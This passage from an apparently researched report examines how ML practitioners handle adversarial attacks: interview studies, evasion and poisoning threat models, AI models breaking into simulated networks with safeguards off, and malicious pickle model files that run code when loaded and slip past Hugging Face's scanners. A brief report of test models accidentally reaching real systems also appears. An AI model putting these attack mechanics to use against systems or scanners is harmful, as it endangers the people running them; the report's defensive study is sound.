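Some of these companies did have defences. Thirteen participants mentioned one, and all 13 named a conventional measure, such as encryption or passwords. Eight also mentioned a measure that would make an AML attack harder, but often they had introduced it for another reason. Three had people checking the system's work, though not to protect it against attackers, and others retrained their models to improve performance. Such accidental protection is easily lost, because a manager who does not know that a manual check hinders attackers may remove it to save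 money.

The practitioners had a more realistic picture than many researchers of how models fit into larger systems. Adversarial machine-learning papers usually attack a single model in isolation, but 11 of the 15 participants described their project as a sequence of steps. Six said that it contained several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five placed the pipeline inside a larger product. They thought this way because their products contained models that passed results to one another and depended on outside libraries and cloud services.

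But the broad view made some participants vague. When interviewers asked one cybersecurity practitioner to specify a threat, the practitioner said it was "like everywhere". A healthcare practitioner said the countermeasures were "all in the API", the interface through which other software uses the model, and could give details only after checking the documentation. To choose a defence, a team needs to know which input an attacker controls and which component that input can affect.

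### Whose job is it?

Many of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed could see only their own part of the pipeline. Data engineers did not know how models would use the data they supplied. Data scientists did not know how others had collected or checked that data, and several assumed it was safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. Bieringer and colleagues' participants differed, perhaps because eight of the 15 were managers at small companies.

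Poisoning shows why a divided pipeline is hard to defend. The attacker tampers with the data at collection, the defence has to work there or during training, and the damage appears only once the model is in use. If three teams handle these stages and rarely talk, each can do its own work well and still miss the attack. Practitioners often had just as little contact with security staff. The banking manager had never worked on a project with the company's security team and said they lived in "two different sets of worlds". Mink and colleagues may have heard more about isolation than they would have from permanent staff, because people who take freelance work may know fewer colleagues in other departments.

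Interview participants disagreed about who should protect the models. An engineer with 14 years of experience said it was the security programmer's job. A data scientist in real estate assigned it to the web developers, and an analyst in government finance assigned it to "the security guys or the IT guys". A software engineer thought the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. None of the people they named would necessarily know how to defend a model, and only one participant worked somewhere with a team dedicated to adversarial machine learning.

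Some participants took responsibility without being asked. The software engineer who would have held the owner responsible had also removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right. Others did only what the company's rules required, so when nobody is assigned to protect a system, its protection depends on who is on the project.

In Bieringer and colleagues' study, four of the 15 participants placed responsibility for adversarial machine-learning threats elsewhere. One called machine-learning security a concern of other teams, and another thought the main weakness lay with the client. The companies were small, so long chains of command and large, separate departments cannot fully explain this.

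Even a willing owner would have to compete for time and money. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that short project deadlines left "no time nor energy" for defences. Participant P07 estimated that adequate protection required three or four experts and millions of dollars a year.

Defences that reduce accuracy were even harder to justify. The government finance analyst said that a bank would refuse to lose money this way, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead. Another participant thought that customers would accept a less accurate model if the project would otherwise collapse. In Bieringer and colleagues' questionnaire, 13 of 14 respondents listed performance among their company's goals for AI, while six listed security.

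Most participants in the later study said that if they had to defend a model, they would first look for a ready-made package or a feature of their cloud platform. Free toolkits for testing and defending models already existed, but none of the 21 knew of any. Several wanted defences built into the popular libraries they already used. That would make defences easier to find and save some work, but a team would still have to decide whether the protection was worth the lost accuracy.

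### Ordinary programmers behave in much the same way

Security is a secondary concern in most software work, so much of the failure to defend machine-learning systems may have little to do with machine learning. The best evidence comes from an experiment reported in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019). Students in the earlier password experiment had given the excuse that they would have taken more care with a commercial product. To test this, the researchers posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelance programmers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They told about half to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the rest.

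The researchers excluded one freelancer who suspected the job was part of a study. Of the remaining freelancers, 13 of the 21 who had the instruction delivered secure storage at the first attempt, compared with four of the 21 who did not. The odds of a secure first submission were about 6.5 times as high with the instruction, but the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere between 1.4 and 37. The researchers also used a lenient standard that counted outdated methods as secure.

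The researchers also varied the pay. Eleven of the 22 freelancers offered €200 delivered a secure first version, compared with six of the 20 offered €100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked 18 of the freelancers with insecure solutions to add security, 12 succeeded. The typical freelancer took about three hours to respond. One said security was not in the requirements, and then asked for an extra €20.

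The freelancers' descriptions of their own practice were unreliable. Thirty said they would store passwords securely even without being told to, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure solution. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that company developers chose more secure methods than students or freelancers, though their choices still depended on whether someone had asked for security.

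Responsibility is also unclear in ordinary software teams. Assal and Chiasson (2018), in *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, interviewed 13 North American developers about 15 teams at different companies. Security was part of most stages of the work in six teams and marginal or absent in the other nine. Company size did not explain the difference. The nine included all seven teams that built web applications or services. This matters for AI because many people who now build on language models come from web development.

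One developer in that group had asked managers about security and learned that the company was not focusing on it "right now". Another said that in two years no reviewer had commented on the security of their code. One team ran security tests only because it expected an outside audit. Another company began testing for security by chance, after a newly hired tester decided to attack the product and found a serious flaw.

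Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same interviews in *Software security in practice* to learn what motivates developers, so their findings are not independent evidence. Developers gave reasons for neglecting security that closely resemble those in machine learning: it was not their responsibility, someone else handled it, or attackers would not care about a small company. One explained that a bad security decision would bring less blame than a bug users could see. For this developer, ignoring security was a sensible response to how the company judged its staff.

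Machine learning adds its own difficulties. Mink and colleagues point out that many ordinary developers in earlier research knew about common vulnerabilities and how to fix them, whereas most of their own participants had failed to understand at least one adversarial machine learning concept before the interview. A programmer told to protect passwords can find a reliable method in a library and add it in an afternoon, but there is no equally settled way to make a model safe against evasion.

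An explicit requirement might therefore help less with machine learning than it did with password storage. It would probably help most with conventional security problems, such as a missing login, where the solution is known and easy to implement. Mink and colleagues asked people about their past work but did not test how they would respond to an instruction.

### Remedies without trials

The researchers mainly recommend giving someone clear responsibility for defending models against attacks. Large companies could hire a specialist in machine-learning security. Smaller ones could train a member of the security team, who could at least handle simple measures such as removing sensitive records from training data. The researchers also recommend "champions", enthusiasts within a machine-learning team who encourage colleagues to think about security and talk to the security staff. Champions have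 improved security culture in ordinary software teams, but they may lack the expertise to defend a model.

Giving security a named owner can also make things worse if everyone else stops paying attention. Mink and colleagues cite earlier research that found this in ordinary software, and they recommend spreading security tasks across the team. Relying on a few experts can create a bottleneck. In one of the better teams that Assal and Chiasson studied, the few people who understood security became "overloaded" because they had to review code on top of their usual work.

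Having machine-learning and security staff work together would address the divided pipeline more directly. A development process like Microsoft's SDL could require both groups to write a threat model together, and would reserve time for it that deadlines could not easily displace. Mink and colleagues also suggest light monitoring as a first step for companies that cannot accept a loss of accuracy. Monitoring leaves the model unchanged, and managers could use it to learn whether anyone is attacking the model.

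A lack of outside pressure may be another reason. Several of the practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed mentioned the GDPR before anyone asked them about privacy. One said that because of it the company could not "just ignore the security aspects". This suggests that they were paying attention to the law, but does not show that their systems were safer. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* argues that without adequate standards, the security of a machine-learning system still depends largely on the individuals who build it.

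The most detailed proposal is a maturity model, a scale that an organisation uses to rate its own practices and plan improvements. *MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) adapts one from ordinary software security. It divides machine-learning work into nine phases, from setting requirements to monitoring, and assigns 19 security practices to them. The practices come from ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures. Each practice has three levels, and an organisation chooses its own target level for each.

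For example, one of the practices is model hardening, making a model more resistant to attack. An organisation is at level 1 if its teams do this when they can, perhaps by adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered inputs with the correct labels. At level 2, hardening is standard for every model. At level 3, it is part of the training process by design, so teams no longer wait for an incident. A questionnaire determines the level. This would force an organisation to discuss practices that nobody currently owns, though the maturity model does not specify who should own them.

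None of these papers reports a trial of its remedies on machine-learning teams. Mink and colleagues and Bieringer and colleagues based their recommendations on interviews and earlier research, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues left validating their model with industry partners for later. A trial would also have to measure both the score and whether attacks succeed, because a company could reach level 2 in model hardening by applying the same weak defence to every model, even if attackers could still get past it.

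## Are practitioners right to discount the attacks that researchers study?

Practitioners are largely right to discount these attacks when deciding what to fix first. Most research on adversarial machine learning (AML) assumes an attacker with more knowledge and access than criminals usually have, while practitioners deal with stolen passwords, unpatched servers, spam and fraud. But outsiders can send queries to more than a third of practitioners' models, and attacks have recently become much cheaper.

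### What the research has rewarded

Researchers who study evasion mostly work with one definition of a successful attack. The attacker starts with an input x that the model f correctly labels y, and looks for an altered version x′ that meets two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The first condition limits the total change to a fixed amount, ε, which for images is usually too small for a person to notice. The second requires the model to get the altered input wrong. To find x′, the attacker typically computes gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who has the model weights can calculate these exactly (a white-box attack). In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, so estimating a gradient takes many queries.

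This definition has lasted partly because it produces a score called robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a model still gets right after an attacker has made the worst changes the limit allows. Researchers can use it to rank defences on the same images, and some have run competitions in which attackers earn points for lowering it. But Evtimov and colleagues point out that the score is calculated for an attacker whose abilities are fixed in advance, and that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. They cite an experiment in which researchers made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting pictures of stop signs and lane markings onto the road. A defence against tiny changes to pixels isn't guaranteed to stop such an attack.

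Many defences failed even against small changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). Those defences made gradients hard to compute without making the model hard to fool. A company that had adopted one would have gained little protection.

Researchers have good reason to assume a powerful attacker. Secrets leak, so many security engineers prefer designs that stay safe even when the attacker knows how they work. A white-box attack is therefore a demanding test of a defence, but its success in a laboratory does not show how often criminals will try it.

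### How attackers behave

The best-known argument for the practitioners' view began at a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence to the contrary. The team included staff from Meta and the security company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or the kind of altered input that AML papers describe.

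They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

However, this sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attack that made the detector confidently wrong would not have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

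Their second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks that depend on volume, including attempts to learn about a model by querying it thousands of times. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether a model was involved. An attacker has to get past all four layers, whereas a typical AML paper tests one model that responds immediately.

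The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on AML. A criminal who pays staff by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's method, but research rarely measures cost this way. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 AML papers among the 1,549 that the top four security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

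These attackers have ample resources. *Facebook Immune System*, an earlier account from inside the company by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes well-funded groups with full-time skilled workers and networks of hijacked computers. Such groups presumably use simple tricks because they work, and could develop better ones if the simple ones stopped working.

The sceptical view is still current in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients, query it freely, or change one feature of the network traffic without affecting others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that much of the earlier research ignored how modern models change over time, which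 can make an attack out of date. But both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so they do not add independent evidence that attackers avoid gradients.

### How much access outsiders have

An attack that needs the training data or a million queries threatens only systems that give attackers that access. In an anonymous, unpaid survey from April to July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). About half of the respondents had models in production. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about products built on language models.

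In the most common arrangement, found in 32.8% of cases, outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but could not get the weights or the training data. In the second most common, at 25.1%, they had no access to anything. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

Practice also differed from research in the number of queries, as the table shows by comparing what published attacks needed with the number practitioners said an outsider could send. Another 19.1% of practitioners did not answer.

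| Number of queries | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Practitioners whose systems allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, and this is usually true for the 52% of systems that allow fewer than 100 queries or none. But a system with no limit is open to every attack in the table. Summed across the rows, about 24% of systems allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for most of the evasion attacks. A team with such a system cannot dismiss the research as unrealistic, although it could remove much of the danger by limiting queries.

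Poisoning research similarly assumes that attackers can alter a substantial share of the training data. Of 16 poisoning papers in a survey that the researchers consulted, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the data and the other three altered more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said outsiders could reach their training data directly.

Attackers could also tamper with public data before a company collects it. Among practitioners whose own training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their training data from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% adapted models that someone else had trained, so they could inherit a backdoor even if nobody tampered with their data. A common reason for dismissing poisoning in the team's 2022 survey was that outsiders cannot reach the company's data. This is often true of the company's database, but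 not of everything that goes into the model.

Access alone does not make a system vulnerable, since an outsider who can query a model may not be able to fool it. The survey also covered only the access that practitioners knew about, and an intruder with a stolen password would have much more.

### Defences outside the model

If attackers have to get through a whole system, defenders can stop them at many points. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every component of a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a bank card stops working after several wrong PINs. They also prefer to leave the main model unchanged and put separate checks in front of it, because engineers can update a check quickly when a new attack appears, whereas retraining a model can disrupt other software that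 depends on its outputs.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and advise most companies against hardening their models at all. They recommend cheaper controls, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining regularly so that attacks go out of date, and having people check a random sample of predictions. They also suggest digitally signing each training example and its label to guard against poisoning, so that any later change is detectable.

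Suppose the insurer's fraud model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and sends anything above 0.5 to an investigator. A typical adversarial machine learning paper would assume the attacker has a copy of the model. The attacker takes a false claim for £4,800 that scores 0.8 and computes the gradients, which show that the score falls fastest if the claim is slightly smaller and the accident slightly later. Cutting the amount by 3% and moving the date by two days lowers the score to 0.45, and the insurer pays. Access controls on the weights would prevent the attacker from computing the gradients, and checking the claim against the garage's records would expose the false date.

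A criminal would be more likely to buy a customer's leaked password, log in, change the bank details and claim for a cracked windscreen. The claim looks like thousands of honest ones, so a model hardened against small changes would approve it too. The insurer could stop this by requiring a second login step, or by delaying payment and contacting the customer whenever bank details change.

A fraudster could also attack the model without mathematics, by filing small claims under several names, noting which ones the insurer pays, and then filing similar claims for larger sums. Better passwords would not help, because the accounts belong to the fraudster. The insurer would need to link claims that share a bank account or phone number and have investigators check a random sample of approved claims.

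Raff and colleagues also provide a simple calculation to decide whether hardening the model is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model handles attacks as well as any other input, and that all mistakes cost the same. Hardening then pays only if it lowers accuracy by less than:

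z = A × p

If the model is 95% accurate and 1% of claims are attacks, hardening can lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%, before it causes more mistakes than it prevents. At 94.05%, the hardened and original models would each make 5,950 mistakes in 100,000 claims. This comparison leaves out the computing needed for training, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as much for the hardened model.

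The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudster who moves money abroad can cost far more than an honest customer who receives too much. If each successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives:

z = kAp / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10, the insurer could accept losing 8.7 points of accuracy, and a hardened model would be worth having even at 87% accuracy. If only one claim in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss falls to about 0.1 points. A company therefore has to estimate how often people attack its model before it can use the formula. That rate may also change, because other fraudsters will copy a trick that works.

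### Why a lack of incidents proves little

Few companies are likely to have that estimate, since none of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners in 2023 to rate how easily they could detect an attack, but discarded the question because the answers centred on the middle of the scale and contained too little information. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* states that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, but it cites another work for this and gives no count, so the claim is hard to assess.

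The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic, but they left out manual attacks, including the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Attackers may also automate their work without using gradients. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an early version of Bieringer and colleagues' interview study, reports evidence of semi-automated fraud against real machine-learning systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who targets the model without gradients, by making random changes to a file and keeping whichever works best.

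Some attacks first described in research papers have later worked against commercial products. In 2005 researchers described a way to get spam past a filter by adding words that are common in honest email. Years later, other researchers extracted a list of features that the antivirus program Cylance used to avoid false alarms. When they inserted items from the list into malicious files, Cylance classified the files as harmless. The researchers reported the flaw to the company, and criminals may never have used it. But even Raff and colleagues concluded that hardening the model was one of the few workable defences, because anyone could buy the program and study it at home. Prompt injection requires even less expertise, since the attacker only has to write instructions in ordinary language.

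### Attacks have become cheaper

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, on why criminals rarely bother with AML. Berlin argued that the main expense is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not calculating an altered input. This was a good argument when only skilled programmers could build such a tool, but it is weaker now that AI systems can do much of the programming.

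The clearest measurement of the change comes from conventional hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range representing a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a much harder range that represents a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes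 and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have detected the intrusion and stopped it within five hours. The price also covers only computing, not the work of choosing a target, avoiding arrest and turning the access into money.

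Switching off safeguards limits the evidence less if attackers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking. AISI later found a smaller gap, but warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent advances.

AI-assisted attacks have so far exploited old weaknesses. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in such attacks since September 2026 but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Several laboratories' models also reached real systems by accident during security tests that summer, and most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

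The NCSC also responded to the Zero Energy result with conventional advice, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. All this supports practitioners who put conventional security first, but not those who assume that nobody would bother to attack a small company. An attacker who can try to break into a network for a few hundred dollars has less reason to choose only large targets.

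### Good judgement or good luck?

If practitioners had weighed the risks and restricted access accordingly, those who knew more about security should have had more tightly closed systems. Grosse and colleagues tested this in their 2023 survey and found that neither general security knowledge nor knowledge of adversarial machine learning predicted who could reach the model, its outputs or its training data. The researchers suggest that the business model or the application may determine access instead. An internal forecasting tool, for example, is closed because no customer needs it. It loses that protection once the company offers it to clients.

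Practitioners still have good reason to put conventional security first. It stops the attacks that criminals use most and removes much of the access that AML requires. An attacker who cannot steal the weights has to send queries, and limiting queries blocks many published methods. Raff and colleagues found that hardening was most useful when a thief had already stolen data about the model or when a company shipped the model to users who could take it apart.

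Teams that adapt a public model should probably also worry more than others, because an attacker can practise on the original. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with such partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. They find this reassuring, but a success rate of one in three is high enough for a fraudster who can keep filing claims.

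Practitioners' weakest reason for low concern is that they have never seen an attack. The insurer may be right not to harden its fraud model, but it can't know that without finding out how many claims one person can file, what claimants can learn from its replies, and how often audits of approved claims find fraud.

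## How safely do developers share and load models?

Many developers still share models in file formats that can run code on the computer that loads them, although security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Shared files and code show what developers do, unlike survey answers. Most studies use data from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, or GitHub, where programmers publish code. Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models by January 2026.

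### Why opening a model can run a program

Python, the main programming language of machine learning, has a built-in module called pickle for saving objects, including trained models, to a file. A model contains tensors, which are grids of numbers such as the model's weights, along with the layers that combine them and perhaps some functions the developer wrote. Pickle saves instructions for rebuilding the model, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file.

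Some instructions only create a number or a list. Others import a function from a library on the computer and call it, for example to turn stored numbers back into a tensor. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that calls a different function, such as one that runs system commands. This function runs while the file loads, before the user asks the model for a prediction. The model may then work normally, giving the user no reason to suspect an attack.

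Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, attribute pickle's popularity to its convenience, since it can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building models, uses pickle for its standard file format, so a researcher could save a model with one line of code and load it with another. Loading these files was reasonably safe while people mostly opened their own or a colleague's. Hugging Face, in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), calls the danger "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding" but says it became unacceptable once strangers began sharing models.

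Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a header that describes each tensor, followed by raw numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so there are no instructions for an attacker to tamper with. Safetensors files also load faster.

The format is safe because it stores so little, so it cannot replace every other format. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out that it cannot save a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the state of an unfinished training run. PyTorch's format can save both. Some developers also need the old format because older software requires it.

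A safetensors file does not contain the model's architecture. That usually comes from a standard library, but the creators of an unusual model may supply their own Python code alongside the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories. These were only 1.7% of the total, but the paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

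Users must turn on the "trust_remote_code" setting to run code supplied with a model, which gives the model's publisher the same power over the computer as a malicious pickle file would. Siddiq and colleagues read roughly 600 online discussions among developers and found that developers were persistently confused about what running this code involves.

### What is in the files on Hugging Face?

In March 2024, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli examined the contents of every model file in the 4,023 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories to identify its format. Of the 22,834 files, 9,368 used safetensors and 13,466 (59%) used formats that the researchers call unsafe.

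The 59% overstates the danger because it includes NumPy files, which hold arrays of numbers, and ONNX files, which move models between toolkits. NumPy's loading function rejects pickled objects unless the user allows them. The team's ONNX attack hid code in the file's descriptive text, which the victim then had to extract and run. Without these two formats, the unsafe share falls to 40%.

The team also checked which files Hugging Face's security scanner had marked as potentially dangerous. The table shows the results for the 13,466 files.

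| Format | Files | Not flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard format (pickle-based) | 8,058 | 3,160 |
| NumPy | 2,357 | 2,357 |
| ONNX | 1,919 | 1,919 |
| HDF5 (used by the toolkits Keras and TensorFlow) | 581 | 581 |
| Plain pickle | 539 | 301 |
| Joblib and TorchScript | 12 | 11 |

The scanner missed 62% of the files, but more than half of those were NumPy or ONNX files, which it did not cover. More worryingly, it missed about 40% of the files in PyTorch's standard format and plain pickle, even though it looked for pickle. Most of these files were presumably harmless, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the scanner catches real attacks.

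To look for real attacks, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Fourteen were malicious, and nine opened a connection that let a stranger control the computer. The other five opened a web browser, listed the files in a folder or printed a message. Their creators were probably experimenting. The team looked up one of the nine on Hugging Face and found that the scanner had flagged a suspicious function in it but had not identified the attack.

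Hugging Face has since added scanners from outside companies. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* tested the combined system in 2025 by uploading attack files with the company's permission. The system labelled two of them "Safe". Both were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face had introduced as a secure option but that none of the scanners could analyse. The system also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can carry code. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people said they would be more comfortable loading a shared model if the site had built-in scanners.

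Pickle still appears to be common. Kellas and colleagues examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. By the end, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 59%, because that study counted files rather than repositories and included other formats.

Another 2025 finding is that Hugging Face repositories offering only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month, and 29 of them were among the 100 most popular on the site. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had 1.7 billion, but Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, so this figure doesn't show which version people loaded.

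In April 2026 Hugging Face described safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site. The company created the format and has an interest in its success. The only figure it gave was "tens of thousands of models", a small part of the site's collection.

### Who switched to safetensors?

The best evidence on how developers adopted safetensors comes from *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, by Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025). They selected 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than safetensors and were last changed in 2024. Of the 4,889 updates to model files in these repositories, 418 (9%) added a safetensors version. Someone who had helped to develop the format made the first of these additions six days after its release. Adoption increased in 2023, but PyTorch's format was still the most common in the sample in 2024.

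Few of these developers had converted their models themselves. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts a PyTorch file and sends the repository's owner a request to add the new version. Accepted requests of this kind made up 95.7% of the 418 updates. Most of the others came after November 2023, more than a year after the format's release.

The sample probably makes the tool look more important than it is. It leaves out newer repositories, whose owners may have chosen safetensors from the start. Accepting a request also counts as a change, so some old repositories may be in the sample only because their owners accepted one.

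Nearly all the owners who used the tool also kept the old file (394 repositories, or 98.7%). This avoids breaking other people's software, but anyone who loads the old file takes the same risk as before. Casey and colleagues recommend deleting the old file, partly because an owner might update one version and forget the other.

The team separately studied 43,596 conversion requests from the tool. Owners had accepted only 13.9%, and 83.5% were still open. Hugging Face staff accepted 93% of the requests they made, while requests from everyone else mostly went unanswered.

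An open request is not necessarily a decision against security. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received unsolicited requests, perhaps about projects they had abandoned years earlier. The acceptance rate also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. In the 27 requests on which at least two people had commented, a common concern was whether the converted model still worked. Developers reported corrupted files, crashes and worse results. The conversion service also had a security flaw, because it had to open pickle files to convert them. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use this to hijack the service.

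Casey and colleagues also analysed 418 posts and discussions about safetensors (the number of updates was also 418, by coincidence). Some developers compared the format's safety with pickle's, but many wanted practical help with loading, converting or fixing a file. One said the format's main advantage was speed rather than protection. The team chose most of the posts for their similarity to a search phrase, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each view was.

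The team concludes that developers are willing to adopt secure formats. The evidence equally supports the explanation that developers adopt them when someone else does the work or when the formats offer a benefit besides security.

### PyTorch changes its default

In late 2022, PyTorch introduced a setting, `weights_only`, that makes loading a pickle file much safer. When it is on, the loading function accepts only a short list of approved functions and data types, enough to rebuild ordinary tensors. But the setting was off by default, so it protected only developers who knew about it and remembered to turn it on.

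In version 2.4, the PyTorch team began warning users that it would turn the setting on by default. It did so in test builds in November 2024 and for everyone in version 2.6, in January 2025. In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki called pickle "inherently unsafe" because a file could import and run any function. The announcement cited a recent case in which an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance had reportedly attacked a large training cluster by inserting malicious code into saved models.

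The new default broke some existing programs. Files that contained only ordinary tensors still loaded, but those that stored a whole model as a Python object produced an error. To load files with NumPy arrays or other special objects, users had to approve each additional function or type. PyTorch called the change an important security improvement in its release notes and warned that it was not compatible with older code.

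To estimate how many popular models the change affected, Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 of the most downloaded repositories that offered only pickle files. They found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the new default would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so the disruption was considerable. But the other 85% needed no changes, and anyone who loaded them with the new version was automatically better protected.

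Some library developers avoided the problem by switching the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, did this because its models use functions that are not on PyTorch's approved list. Someone who loads a Flair model through the library therefore does so without the protection, and may not know it. The remaining safeguard is Hugging Face's scanner, which marks one of Flair's popular models as suspicious even though Kellas and colleagues reviewed it and found it harmless. They had to read the library's source code to do so, which few users would do for every model.

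Their own tool, PickleBall, is designed to avoid this choice between safety and compatibility. It analyses a library's code to work out which functions the library's models need, then allows only those. In a test, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. About one in five harmless models failed to load, which would tempt some developers to turn the protection off again.

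Safe loading settings can also have flaws. *CVE-2026-24747*, an entry in the Debian Linux security tracker, describes an error in PyTorch's restricted loading that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed the error in version 2.10.0, but the entry lists the older versions in two Debian releases as vulnerable.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports six flaws in Keras and Skops, both of which advertised safe ways to load a complete model. Each flaw let a malicious model run code, and the developers have fixed all six. In one case, the Keras "safe mode" had no effect on an older type of file and gave the user no warning. While discussing the fixes, Google's security team told the researchers that a safe mode was not really possible in Python, because "models are code".

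### Do secure defaults achieve what awareness did not?

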